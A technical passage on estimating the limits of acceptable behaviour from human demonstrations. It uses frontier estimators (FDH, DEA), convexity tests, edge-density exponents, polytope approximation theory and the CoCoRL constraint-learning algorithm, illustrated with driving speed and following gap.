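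More drivers do not necessarily fix this. The random variation in an average over n drivers shrinks like n^(-1/2), and an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the bias shrinks faster. Kneip and colleagues showed in 2015 that the bias in DEA does so with at most two features under variable returns, or three under constant returns. With five features and variable returns, the bias shrinks like n^(-1/3). Going from 1,000 drivers to a million then reduces the bias to a tenth of its size, but the interval narrows to about a thirtieth of its width, so it becomes more likely to miss the true average.

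Their solution is to estimate the bias by comparing half-samples with the whole, as described for the FDH, and subtract it. When there are too many features for this correction to be enough, the analyst also averages only some of the scores, which widens the interval enough to make the remaining bias negligible. With five features, variable returns and 1,000 drivers, that means averaging about 100 scores, each still computed from the full sample. Simar and Zelenyuk found that these intervals tend to be too narrow in small samples, because the estimated scores also understate how much drivers vary. They used the bias estimate to correct the variance too, which improved the intervals in every simulation they tried.

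### When the average of two acceptable acts is unacceptable

A car can pass a stalled lorry on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths hits the lorry. If the car's sideways position is a feature, DEA would classify that average path as allowed after one demonstration of passing on each side.

Economists often defend convexity by pointing out that a factory can divide its time. If one method makes 10 units a day and another makes 20, a factory that spends half the month on each averages 15. Inputs average the same way if switching costs nothing. A driver who alternates between two acceptable acts also produces an acceptable average over time, but never performs the act halfway between them. Convexity is therefore easier to defend for long-run averages over mixtures of policies than for single acts.

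Convexity can also fail when free disposal holds. Suppose people accept speeds up to 0.3 at gaps below 0.5, and up to 0.8 at gaps of 0.5 or more. Given the acceptable demonstrations (0.1, 0.28) and (0.5, 0.78), DEA estimates a limit of 0.47 at a gap of 0.25, where the true limit is 0.3. As demonstrations accumulate, the DEA estimate approaches the smallest convex set that contains the true acceptable set, and its limit at a gap of 0.25 rises towards 0.55. Eventually, about 19% of the area that DEA permits is forbidden. FDH approaches the correct frontier, but more slowly than DEA approaches the wrong one.

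Whether a set is convex can also depend on how the designer measures a feature. In the driving example, the frontier is a straight line when the designer records squared speed. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows roughly with the cube of speed, so a designer who recorded this power instead would get the frontier x^(3/2), which bends upward. DEA would then approach the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At x = 0.25, this line allows a cubed speed of 0.25, or a speed of 0.63, which is above the limit of 0.5. Free disposal does not have this problem, because cubing the speed leaves the order of any two speeds unchanged.

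DEA may still be usable when the non-convexity comes from a discrete choice that the designer has noticed. The designer can sort the demonstrations into passes on the left and passes on the right, then fit a separate estimate to each group without averaging across them. This works only if the set is convex within each group. If each group has half the data, the error with two features grows by a factor of about 1.6.

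### Testing for convexity

Economists have often skipped this check. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2013) point out in *Testing Hypotheses in Nonparametric Models of Production* that practitioners use DEA far more often than the FDH, and so assume convexity at least implicitly. Simar and Wilson's 2026 survey cites six studies whose data do not support the assumption.

Kneip and colleagues' test compares average efficiency scores from the FDH and DEA. If the set is convex, both estimators approach the same frontier, so the bias-corrected averages should be close; otherwise the estimators approach different frontiers and the difference persists. The analyst randomly splits the data and computes each average from a separate part, because the usual comparison with a normal distribution is invalid when both come from the full sample. The FDH gets the larger part because it converges more slowly. With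 two features and 1,000 demonstrations, about 844 go to the FDH and 156 to DEA.

Different random splits can give different results, and a dishonest analyst could keep splitting until one gave the desired result. *A Fast Method for Implementing Hypothesis Tests with Multiple Sample Splits* (Simar and Wilson, 2024) provides a simple rule for combining many splits. For a test at the 5% level with 1,000 splits, the analyst rejects convexity if more than 50 of them give a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 squared. If the set is convex, about 0.25% of splits should produce such a value on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that more than 5% of them do is at most 0.25/5, or 5%. The rule takes about a thousandth of the computing time of an earlier bootstrap method. In simulations, it rejected convexity less often than the nominal level when the set was convex, and still detected reasonable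 departures from convexity.

Applying the test to demonstrations raises further difficulties, though this is again an inference. The test keeps convexity unless there is evidence against it, while a cautious designer would want evidence for convexity before permitting averages that nobody has demonstrated. Simar and Wilson warn that failing to reject convexity does not show that it holds, and they call the FDH the safest choice. An average over all drivers can also hide a small forbidden area, such as the patch of road under a stalled lorry, and one permitted path through that area is enough to cause a crash.

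A rejection of convexity can mislead too, because the test depends only on where demonstrations fall. If drivers avoid some middle range of speeds out of habit, the data may look non-convex even though people would accept those speeds. The designer would have to ask people whether those speeds are acceptable.

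## How thinly demonstrations cover the edge sets the speed of learning

The convergence rates given so far for the free disposal hull (FDH) and data envelopment analysis (DEA) assume that demonstrations are about as common right at the limit as just below it. But careful drivers rarely get near the limit, while a courier in a hurry may drive at it most of the time. Daouia and colleagues worked out how much this affects the FDH's rate.

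The *edge exponent* β describes the density of demonstrations near the frontier. If t is the distance from a demonstrated speed up to the limit at that gap, the density is proportional to t^β when t is small.

- If β is positive, demonstrations thin out to nothing at the limit. With β = 1, they are half as common 0.01 below the limit as 0.02 below it.
- If β is zero, the density stays positive up to the limit and then drops abruptly to zero. Uniform sampling has this property, and most econometric work on frontiers assumes it.
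- If β is negative, demonstrations pile up at the limit. With β = −1/2, halving the distance raises the density by 41%.

The exponent must be greater than −1, because otherwise the total probability would be infinite.

*Multivariate boundary regression models* (Selk, Tillier and Marigliano, 2021) expresses the same idea by making the chance that a data point lies within t of the frontier proportional to t^(β+1). The model assumes that this chance is the same for all inputs, which is doubtful for drivers because they may hold back more at short gaps than at long ones. Daouia and colleagues let β vary with the input, so the limit can be harder to learn at some gaps than at others.

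### From the exponent to the rate

As before, the FDH estimate falls short by more than s when every demonstration misses a small region just under the frontier, whose volume is proportional to s^d. Points in the region are typically at a distance of order s from the frontier, so the density there is proportional to s^β. The chance that one demonstration lands in the region is therefore about ℓs^(β+d), where ℓ is a constant. Among n demonstrations, one will typically land there once s is about n^(-1/(β+d)), so the convergence rate is

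n^(-1/(β+d)), or n^(-1/(β+p+1)) with p inputs and one output.

Earlier work had proved this for one input, and Daouia and colleagues extended it to any number. Their proof requires the frontier to rise smoothly with every input. They also give the average error:

mean shortfall ≈ Γ(1 + 1/(β+d)) / (nℓ)^(1/(β+d)).

Setting β to 0 gives the formula used earlier for uniform demonstrations. As before, applying a theorem about firms to drivers is an inference.

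### The same limit, demonstrated in different ways

Suppose that drivers in the gap-and-speed example are cautious, and that the density of their demonstrations is proportional to the distance from the limit. The density is then 4(√x − y), where the factor of 4 makes the total probability 1. At x = 0.25, the region is again roughly a triangle, s tall and s wide. At a gap u shorter than 0.25, it contains the speeds within s − u of the limit. Adding up the density over these speeds gives 2(s − u)², and adding that up over u from 0 to s gives

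chance of landing in the region ≈ 2s³/3.

So ℓ is 2/3 and the mean shortfall is 0.893 × (1.5/n)^(1/3), or about 1.02/n^(1/3).

At the other extreme, suppose every demonstration lies exactly on the limit, with the gaps uniform between 0 and 1. The estimate at x = 0.25 comes from the demonstration with the longest gap not exceeding 0.25. On average, that gap is about 1/n shorter than 0.25. The frontier has slope 1 there, so the estimated speed limit is also about 1/n too low.

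The table adds an intermediate case with β = −1/2. The third column counts only demonstrations at a gap of 0.25.

| Demonstrators | β | Share within 0.01 of the limit | Mean shortfall at x = 0.25 | Demonstrations needed for a mean shortfall of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0.04% | 1.02/n^(1/3) | 1.07 million |
| Uniform | 0 | 2% | 1.02/n^(1/2) | 10,500 |
| Often near the limit | −1/2 | 14% | 1.02/n^(2/3) | 1,030 |
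| Always on the limit | none | 100% | 1/n | 100 |

Learning from cautious drivers takes so many demonstrations because very few of the demonstrations are useful. When s is 0.01, only one cautious demonstration in 1.5 million lands in the region that matters, compared with one in 13,000 under uniform sampling and one in 100 when every demonstration is on the limit.

A few edge demonstrations can therefore make the estimate from a cautious dataset much more accurate. With 900 cautious demonstrations, the mean shortfall is about 0.11. Adding 100 demonstrations on the limit, again with uniform gaps, reduces it to about 0.01. The original 900 then contribute almost nothing to the estimate at that gap.

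Demonstrators can also speed up learning without changing the exponent. One example in Daouia and colleagues' paper has the same square-root frontier. In driving terms, the gaps are uniform and the average speed is three-quarters of the limit. The density at the limit is high but finite, so β is still 0. At x = 0.25, that density is four times what it is under uniform sampling, so an error of 0.01 takes only about 2,600 demonstrations, but halving the error still takes four times as much data.

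### How many demonstrations a given error takes

Ignoring constants, the FDH needs about e^(-(β+d)) demonstrations to reach an error of e. If all the demonstrations are spread out along the frontier, the FDH needs about e^(-(d-1)), because the frontier has one dimension fewer than the feature space. The general formula gives the same result in the limit as β approaches −1.

Switching from uniform to edge demonstrations speeds up learning as much as removing one feature, while caution with β = 1 slows it as much as adding one. For an error of 0.1, the first change divides the required number of demonstrations by ten and the second multiplies it by ten, however many features there are. With three features, the FDH needs about 10,000 cautious demonstrations, 1,000 uniform ones or 100 at the edge. With ten features, the numbers are 100 billion, 10 billion and 1 billion, so the task is infeasible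 even with edge demonstrations unless the designer can assume more about the acceptable set or use fewer features.

Switching to a smoother estimate does not necessarily help. Girard, Iouditski and Nazin (2011), in *Linear Programming Problems for L1-Optimal Frontier Estimation*, fit the smooth curve that covers all the data with the least area beneath it. For uniform data with one input and a known bound on the frontier's steepness, the average error of their estimate shrinks like n^(-1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. No method can guarantee a faster rate under these assumptions, and the FDH already achieves n^(-1/2) at a typical gap.

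DEA can be faster because it assumes convexity, but thin coverage should slow it down too. The region that matters for DEA is about h² deep and h wide in the other directions, so the density there is proportional to h^(2β). Repeating the earlier argument gives a rate of n^(-2/(d+1+2β)). This is a rough derivation, not a theorem by Daouia and colleagues, whose results concern the FDH. With two features, going from β = 0 to β = 1 changes DEA's rate from n^(-2/3) to n^(-2/5), so halving the error goes from requiring 2.8 times as many demonstrations to requiring 5.7 times as many. For both estimators, raising β by 1 doubles this multiple.

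### Checking whether a dataset is thin at the edge

A collector usually doesn't know the edge exponent β but can try to estimate it from the data. Daouia and colleagues provide two estimators of the *tail index* ρ, which equals β + d, where d is the number of features. Subtracting d from an estimate of ρ gives an estimate of β.

The simpler one adapts a method by the statistician James Pickands. To use it at a gap x, the collector takes all the demonstrations with gaps no longer than x and sorts them by speed. If S_k is the kth highest speed, the estimate is

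ρ ≈ log 2 / log[(S_2k − S_4k) / (S_k − S_2k)].

This works because the kth highest speed is typically about (k/(nℓ))^(1/ρ) below the limit. Doubling k therefore multiplies both that distance and the gap between the kth and 2kth highest speeds by 2^(1/ρ). The unknown limit cancels out of the calculation.

Suppose the 25th, 50th and 100th highest speeds are 0.442, 0.418 and 0.384. The gaps between them are 0.024 and 0.034, a ratio of 1.42. This makes ρ about 2, so with two features β is about 0. Cautious demonstrators with β = 1 would give a ratio of about 1.26.

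The other estimator, the moment estimator, subtracts the logarithm of the (k+1)th highest speed from the logarithm of each of the k highest speeds. It then combines the average of these differences with the average of their squares.

Either way, the collector has to choose k. If k is too small, the estimate is noisy, and if k is too large, the estimate includes demonstrations too far from the limit to be relevant. Daouia and colleagues suggest computing the estimate for many values of k and choosing a value around which the estimate changes least. They also recommend checking that the two estimators lead to similar conclusions.

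The tail index ρ also determines how much more data of the same kind a collector needs to improve the estimate. Halving the FDH's error takes 2^ρ times as many demonstrations, or four times as many when ρ is 2 and eight times as many when ρ is 3. A collector who finds ρ close to 3 with two features should consider asking for edge demonstrations instead.

It also matters for the half-sample correction described earlier. A designer who assumes β = 0 when it is really 1 will recover only about 63% of the shortfall. If β is really −1/2, the same assumption overstates the shortfall by about 42%, and adding that overestimate to the limit could permit forbidden speeds.

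These estimators need a lot of data. In Daouia and colleagues' simulations, where the true ρ was 2, Pickands' method had a typical error of about 0.2 with 5,000 qualifying points and 0.5 with 1,250, and it was useless with 312. The moment estimator did better with 312 points, but its typical error was about 1, as large as the difference in ρ between uniform and cautious demonstrators.

Only demonstrations with gaps up to x qualify. In the driving example, one in eight uniform demonstrations has a gap of 0.25 or less, so getting 1,000 qualifying points takes about 8,000 demonstrations. Thin coverage is also harder to measure. According to the paper's variance formula, the error of Pickands' method with 5,000 qualifying points rises from 0.2 to about 0.45 when ρ goes from 2 to 3.

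A company with millions of recorded trips could run these checks at many gaps. A small project has little reason to run them, because it would improve its estimate more with 100 demonstrations on the limit than by using thousands of ordinary ones to learn about β.

Neither estimator can detect a margin that everyone keeps. A fixed margin prevents the estimate from reaching the true limit, whereas a positive β only slows learning. If all drivers stay at least 0.1 below the limit and are spread uniformly below that, their demonstrations look exactly like those of drivers who go right up to a lower limit, √x − 0.1. The estimated β will be close to 0, as if the edge were well covered, and the estimated limit at x = 0.25 will approach 0.4 instead of the true 0.5.

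### How close people come to a limit

Research on learning constraints from demonstrations provides little evidence about which β to expect from people. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) defines margins as differences in reward between better and worse groups of demonstrations, and trained software produced all the demonstrations.

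Experiments on movement are more informative. In *Risk Optimisation During Ongoing Movements*, Zahno, Beck and colleagues asked 20 people to throw balls in virtual reality at a target circle with a 30 cm radius. Hitting the target earned 100 points, but hitting a penalty circle that overlapped it lost 500. *Optimizing risk in action* describes a throwing task with penalties of up to 2,000 points and three distances between the circles. Decision theory predicts that people should aim away from the penalty circle because their throws are imprecise. People did so, and they shifted their throws further when the penalty circle was closer to the target.

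The size of the margin also depends on how steady the person is. In *Suboptimal movements under risk due to experimentally imposed anisotropic endpoint variance*, Tassinari, Hudson and Landy made people's rapid pointing movements less precise and found that most people then aimed further from the penalty. People did not adjust ideally when the variation was larger in one direction than in another. If drivers behave similarly, a collector who wants demonstrations close to the limit should choose drivers with precise control.

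A margin of this kind does not necessarily make β positive. Suppose a driver aims for a speed 0.1 below the limit and varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, and so exceeds the limit about 2% of the time. If the collector discards those runs, the density of the rest is still positive at the limit, so β is 0. At x = 0.25, the density is about three-quarters of the density under uniform sampling, assuming that gaps are uniform.

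If the driver aims 0.2 below the limit instead, β is still 0, but the density at the limit is only about 1/560 of the uniform density and rises steeply with distance from the limit. In a sample of ordinary size, the data would therefore look as if β were large, and learning would be slow.

These experiments also had visible boundaries and known penalties. A driver, by contrast, has to guess how small a gap other people will accept, so the driver's margin may have to allow for uncertainty about the limit as well as imprecise control.

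### People who are trying to teach

All of this concerns people simply doing a task. They behave differently when a collector asks them to show someone else how to do it.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested this in two online experiments with 60 people each. Some participants earned a bonus for performing the task themselves, and others earned one based on how well another person did after watching them. In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Those showing the task chose routes that made the goal clearer on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing it.

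The second experiment is closer to learning a limit. The grid had three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or take away points, and participants knew which were which. Participants doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when safe white ones were available. The demonstrators also returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Both groups earned about the same rewards in the task.

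The detours also helped a learning algorithm. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard method of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what a demonstrator is trying to maximise. It learned the true rewards better from people who were trying to teach, even though it did not account for that intent.

The experiment shows that people will perform acceptable acts they have no practical reason to perform if they think a learner needs to see them. Driving at the limit could be another such act, although the experiment did not measure distance from a limit, since each tile was either safe or dangerous.

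In a rectangle game, people chose examples near the edge. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, showed 18 students a series of rectangles and asked them to mark two points for each one, inside or outside it, to help a learner guess the rectangle. The researchers divided each rectangle into a three-by-three grid and found that the inside points were nearly seven times as dense in the four corner cells as in the other five.

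Corners are the best possible choice for a learner that uses the closure. Two demonstrations at exactly opposite corners are enough, because the smallest rectangle containing them is the true rectangle. But each corner cell extended a third of the way across the rectangle, so the students may not have chosen the exact corners, and we can't infer β from the result.

A study with a robot gave a less encouraging result. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects from least to most graspable and labelled each one as graspable or not. They then showed the robot as few of the photographs as they thought necessary. (The robot was not actually learning.)

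No participants started near the boundary; twenty started with the object they considered most graspable, and six with the least graspable. Most said afterwards that they wanted to begin with clear examples. A learner that sees only acceptable examples would learn almost nothing about the boundary from the most graspable object.

Khan and colleagues suggest a good reason for this choice. Objects differ in many ways, and the participants may have worried that the robot would attend to the wrong one. A pair of extreme examples makes the relevant feature stand out. In the rectangle game, by contrast, only position mattered, and the teacher could see the exact boundary. Many participants teaching the robot also moved towards the boundary later, and the average sequence contained about eight examples.

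This suggests that people collecting demonstrations should tell demonstrators which features the learner already measures and ask for the highest speed they consider acceptable at each gap. A request to show good driving may produce very safe examples. These suggestions are inferences from simple games, and demonstrations at the limit are also more likely to include mistakes.

None of these experiments measured how far demonstrations lie from a limit on acceptable behaviour, so β for human demonstrations remains unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to learn the limit in some other way, for example by asking a panel of people which speeds they accept at each gap. They could then compare drivers told just to drive with drivers told to show the limit. Knowing the limit would reveal any fixed margin and make β much easier to estimate. With k demonstrations in a narrow band below a known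 limit, the standard error is about (β + 1)/√k, so 100 demonstrations would be enough to tell uniform drivers from cautious ones.

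## Which points on the edge are worth demonstrating

A collector who can ask for edge demonstrations must also choose where on the frontier to put them. Geometers have studied this problem for convex sets by placing N points on a set's boundary and measuring how much of the set their convex hull leaves out. The hull is a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and corners, which in two dimensions is a polygon. If each point stands for a demonstration, a learner that assumes convexity would permit exactly the points in the hull. DEA adds free disposal, which can only bring the estimate closer to the true set. Applying theorems about convex bodies to human demonstrations is again an inference.

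### Ten points on a circle

*From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2026) starts with a regular polygon whose N corners lie on a circle of radius 1. The polygon's area is (N/2) sin(2π/N) and the circle's is π. For large N, the difference is about 2π³/(3N²). The polygon is farthest from the circle halfway between two adjacent corners, where the distance is 1 − cos(π/N), or about π²/(2N²).

| Points N | Missing area | Share of the circle | Largest distance |
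|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.203 | 6.5% | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.07% | 0.0005 |

Ten times as many points make both errors about a hundred times smaller.

Hoehner cites a 1951 theorem by Macbeath that, for a given number of corners, the best inscribed polytope covers at least as large a share of any convex set's volume as it does of an ellipsoid's. With two features, the circle is therefore the hardest case, and ten well-placed demonstrations are enough to cover at least 93.5% of any convex acceptable set.

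With d features, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so N points divide it into patches about N^(-1/(d-1)) wide. If the boundary is smooth, the error is again about the square of that width, or N^(-2/(d-1)).

### Inside the set or on its boundary

Random points on the boundary achieve the same rate. Prochno, Schütt and Werner (2021), in *Best and random approximation of a convex body by a polytope*, set out two theorems about the average missing volume:

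- For points drawn uniformly inside a smooth convex set, it shrinks like N^(-2/(d+1)), as with DEA.
- For points drawn on the boundary, it shrinks like N^(-2/(d-1)).

The boundary theorem requires that, at every boundary point, a ball of some fixed radius fit inside the set and touch the boundary there, which rules out corners. A larger ball touching at the same point must contain the whole set, which rules out flat faces. The density of the points must also be continuous and positive everywhere on the boundary.

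Ignoring constants, an error of e takes e^(-(d+1)/2) demonstrations inside the set or e^(-(d-1)/2) on its boundary. The second number is smaller by a factor of 1/e, however many features there are. (The FDH saves the same factor.) For an error of 0.01, that means a hundred times fewer demonstrations:

| Features d | Inside the set | On the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 |
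| 5 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 billion | 1 billion |

Sampling inside the set is wasteful because, out of N points with d features, only about N^((d-1)/(d+1)) become corners of the hull. With five features, a million interior points produce about 10,000 corners, and about 10,000 boundary points would have given the same accuracy.

*Expected intrinsic volumes and facet numbers of random beta-polytopes* (Kabluchko, Temesvari and Thäle, 2017) studies a family of distributions that connects the two cases. The points lie in a ball of radius 1 with density proportional to (1 − r²)^β, where r is the distance from the centre, so β is the edge exponent. As β falls towards −1, the points concentrate near the surface. The rough rate derived earlier for DEA, n^(-2/(d+1+2β)), matches the interior theorem's rate at β = 0 and approaches the boundary theorem's rate as β approaches −1.

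In the driving example, a straight line between two edge demonstrations at speeds a and b cuts off an area of (b − a)³/6 under the curve y = √x. To miss an area of only 0.001, or 0.15% of the acceptable set, a collector sampling uniformly over the set needs about 21,000 demonstrations. A collector who already has the two ends of the curve, (0, 0) and (1, 1), needs about 30 more on the curve at random speeds, or 12 at evenly spaced speeds.

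Even spacing helps because random points leave some wide gaps. With two features, random boundary points miss six times as much area as the best-placed ones. With three features, the ratio is about 2.2, based on the constants in Hoehner's survey, and it approaches 1 as the number of features grows.

### Bends deserve more demonstrations than flat stretches

The *curvature* κ of a curve at a point measures how sharply it bends there, and equals 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. Between two edge demonstrations a short distance w apart, the hull falls short of the frontier by up to κw²/8 and misses an area of about κw³/12.

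To minimise the largest distance, a collector should make the distance the same in every gap between neighbouring demonstrations. The spacing w should then be proportional to κ^(-1/2), where κ is the curvature of the edge, and the density of demonstrations to κ^(1/2). To minimise the total missing area, the collector should make the missing area the same in every gap, which makes the density proportional to κ^(1/3). A bend with eight times the curvature of another stretch therefore needs about 2.8 times as many demonstrations per unit of length to minimise the largest distance, and twice as many to minimise the total missing area.

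For any number of features, κ stands for the product of the curvatures in the d − 1 principal directions along the surface. If f is the density of random points on the boundary, the average missing volume is approximately

c × N^(-2/(d-1)) × ∫ κ^(1/(d-1)) / f^(2/(d-1)),

where c depends only on d and the integral runs over the boundary. It is smallest when f is proportional to κ^(1/(d+1)). Schütt and Werner (2022), in *Affine surface area*, recount that they proved this at about the same time as Matthias Reitzner, whose version required a twice-differentiable boundary with positive curvature everywhere.

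When error is measured by largest distance, the exponent on κ is 1/2 regardless of the number of features. Hoehner describes a theorem by Peter Gruber that the corners of the best polytopes have density proportional to √κ. For random boundary points, *Random approximation of convex bodies in Hausdorff metric* (Prochno, Schütt and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Glasauer and Schneider that the error depends on the largest value of √κ/f on the boundary, so the best density f is again proportional to √κ. The error shrinks like (log N/N)^(2/(d-1)), slightly more slowly than with the best placement, because random points usually leave an unusually wide gap somewhere on the boundary.

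The curvature of the square-root frontier is 2/(1 + 4x)^(3/2). It falls from 2 at a gap of zero to 0.18 at a gap of 1, so more of the demonstrations should be at short gaps. Spacing them evenly by speed minimises the missing area. The collector should therefore ask for speeds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, each at the shortest acceptable gap.

The table compares this placement with two others when N is large. The last two columns show each error divided by the smallest error possible with the same number of demonstrations.

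| Placement | Share at gaps below 0.25 | Missing area | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density κ^(1/3), even in speed | 50% | 1 | 1.41 |
| Density κ^(1/2) | 56% | 1.05 | 1 |
| Even along the curve | 39% | 1.21 | 3.08 |

When error is measured by missing area, the exact weighting matters little. A collector who ignores curvature and spaces demonstrations evenly along the curve needs only about 10% more of them. When error is measured by largest distance, the same collector needs about 75% more. Both increases are tiny compared with the number of extra demonstrations needed when sampling inside the set.

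Spacing demonstrations evenly by gap is much worse than spacing them evenly by speed. The frontier is nearly vertical at short gaps, so asking for the highest acceptable speed at gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on puts very few demonstrations on that part of it. With both ends included, eleven demonstrations spaced by gap miss 3.7 times as much area as eleven spaced by speed, and with 101 demonstrations the ratio is 12. The density of demonstrations along the curve falls to zero at the short-gap end, which breaks a condition of the boundary theorem, and the missing area shrinks like N^(-3/2) instead of N^(-2).

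The points that minimise largest distance also depend on the choice of units. Switching speed from kilometres to miles per hour moves them, because rescaling one axis changes which distances are largest, though it doesn't move the points that minimise missing area. A designer who uses largest distance therefore has to decide first what change in speed counts as equal to a given change in gap.

Curvature is also the right guide when the polytope may cross the frontier. Grote and Werner (2017), in *Approximation of smooth convex bodies by random polytopes*, found that the same density, κ^(1/(d+1)), minimizes their bound on the error. With two features, the constants in Hoehner's survey imply that the best such polygon has three-eighths of the error of the best polygon inside the set, but part of its error comes from permitting forbidden points.

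### Frontiers with flat faces

Suppose people accept speeds up to twice the gap until the gap reaches 0.25, where the limit is 0.5. The limit then rises in a straight line to 0.8 at a gap of 1. The frontier has three corners, at (0, 0), (0.25, 0.5) and (1, 0.8). With one demonstration at each, DEA recovers the acceptable set exactly. A fourth demonstration at (0.5, 0.6) adds nothing to the estimate because it lies on the line between two corners.

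The collector may still learn something from it. If (0.5, 0.6) is known to be the limit at that gap, and the corners on either side are also at the limit, convexity implies the frontier is straight between them. The collector can then stop asking about that stretch.

The same reasoning holds with any number of features, since a polytope is the convex hull of its corners. Curvature weighting fails here because the faces have zero curvature and only the corners matter.

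Random sampling of the boundary is a slow way to get close to the corners. Prochno and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that, for any convex set inside a polytope, at least one of the polytope's farthest points from that set is a corner. With N random boundary points in d dimensions, this largest distance shrinks like N^(-1/(d-1)). With five features, halving it takes 16 times as many demonstrations, whereas a collector who knew the corners could eliminate the error with one demonstration at each.

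Random demonstrations on the edge miss much less of the acceptable set when it has flat faces than when it is smooth. Reitzner, Schütt and Werner (2019), in *The convex hull of random points on the boundary of a simple polytope*, proved that with N random boundary points in d dimensions, the missing volume shrinks like N^(-d/(d-1)) when exactly d faces meet at every corner. With five features, that is N^(-5/4), compared with N^(-1/2) for a smooth set. The AI's estimate can therefore cover nearly all acceptable behaviour while still excluding the most extreme acceptable combinations.

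Reitzner and colleagues explain the loss with a cube. They mark a small patch around one corner on each adjoining face, so that a random point has a 1/N chance of landing in one of the patches. The chance that all N points miss the patches is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. When that happens, the hull cuts off the corner.

With ten features, a cube also has 1,024 corners. Free disposal can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. If people have a separate limit for each feature and accept any combination within those limits, a single demonstration at all ten limits recovers the whole set. Ten demonstrations that each reached one limit and stayed well within the others would not recover it, because neither free disposal nor averaging produces a point at all ten limits.

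A collector may not have to look for corners, because people who maximise a weighted sum of the features tend to end up at them.

### Choosing the next demonstration

One systematic way to place points uses the *convex floating body*. Imagine cutting a slice of volume δ off a convex set with a straight cut, and doing this from every direction. The floating body is what remains after removing all of these slices. The algorithm, which Prochno and colleagues describe in the 2021 survey, works as follows:

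1. Choose any point on the boundary.
2. Find a slice of volume δ that contains none of the chosen points, except perhaps on the cut itself.
3. Add the boundary point in that slice that is farthest from the cut.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such slice is left.

The rule is greedy because each new point goes into a part of the set that earlier points missed, without regard to later points. When the rule stops, the hull contains the whole floating body.

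In the driving example, let δ be 1/6,000. Away from the ends of the curve, each slice of size δ spans exactly 0.1 in speed, and the point farthest from the cut is at the middle speed. The algorithm continues until no two neighbouring demonstrations are 0.1 or more apart in speed. Each new demonstration is at least 0.05 in speed from all the earlier ones, so the algorithm uses at most about twice as many demonstrations as even spacing would.

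The algorithm adapts to both kinds of frontier. For smooth sets, its error shrinks at the best possible rate, N^(-2/(d-1)), and the bound on that error is about d times the best possible error. For polytopes, the bound shrinks faster than any power of N, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the exact corners. The theorem's bound on the number of points contains a factor of e^(16d), about 80 trillion with two features, so it establishes the rate but cannot be used to plan how many demonstrations to collect.

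All of these methods require the collector to know the frontier already. Curvature weighting requires its curvature, the rule for flat faces requires its corners, and the floating-body algorithm requires the volume of each slice. A collector who knew all this would not need demonstrations, so in practice collection has to proceed in rounds, with each round giving a better idea of where the next demonstrations should go.

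Suppose the first round produces four demonstrations, (0.04, 0.2), (0.16, 0.4), (0.64, 0.8) and (1, 1), and the demonstrators confirm that each is at the limit. The neighboring demonstrations that are farthest apart are the second and third. The straight line between them gives a lower bound for the limit there. Convexity also gives an upper bound, because the frontier must stay below the line through the first two demonstrations, extended to the right, and the line through the last two, extended to the left. These lines meet at (0.28, 0.6), where the lower bound is 0.5. The limit at a gap of 0.28 is therefore between 0.5 and 0.6, and the bounds are farthest apart there.

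Asking for the highest acceptable speed at that gap gives 0.53. This reduces the missing area between the second and third demonstrations from 0.0107 to 0.0037. The best single point, (0.36, 0.6), would have reduced it to 0.0027, but the collector could not have known that without knowing the curve.

With many features, there are many such places to choose from. Researchers in optimisation face a similar choice when they enclose an unknown convex set in a polytope and refine the polytope one corner at a time. *Outer approximation algorithms for convex vector optimization problems* (2021) proposes several rules for choosing the next corner with little computation, including one that picks the most isolated corner.

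Kamenev (2018), in *Optimal non-adaptive approximation of convex bodies by polytopes*, compares adaptive methods, which choose each question in light of earlier answers, with methods that fix every question in advance. In one kind of question, the collector specifies weights for the features and asks for the largest weighted sum that any acceptable behaviour can reach. With d features and m such questions fixed in advance, the largest distance between the estimated and true frontiers shrinks no faster than m^(-1/(d-1)) for the hardest convex sets, while adaptive methods can reach m^(-2/(d-1)). Ignoring constants, five features and 10,000 questions give an error of 0.1 for fixed questions and 0.01 for adaptive ones. The advantage disappears if the designer knows beforehand that the frontier is smooth and how flat it can get.

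Even a fixed list of questions works well if the collector instead presents points spread evenly around the outside of the acceptable set and asks for the nearest acceptable behaviour to each. Kamenev proves that this achieves the rate m^(-2/(d-1)) for every convex set, smooth or not. More of the answers fall on sharp bends and corners, because these are nearest to a larger share of the outside points. Kamenev uses the answers to build a polytope around the set. That polytope would permit some forbidden behaviour, so a cautious learner should use the convex hull of the answers instead.

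For a driver, the question would be how to correct an unacceptable act with the smallest change. For the tailgater from the first section, with a gap of 0.25 and a speed of 0.7, the answer would be a gap of about 0.35 and a speed of 0.59.

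## Safe sets built from demonstrated policies

People who pursue a goal as far as the limits allow tend to end up at corners of the acceptable set, so they may demonstrate its edges without being asked. Lindner and colleagues built a learning algorithm called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) around this idea. It resembles data envelopment analysis, but each point represents a whole policy, such as a way of driving, rather than a single moment on the road.

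The algorithm models sequential choice as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). At each step the system takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and incurs one or more costs. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward among those that keep every expected total cost under its threshold. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight in these totals.

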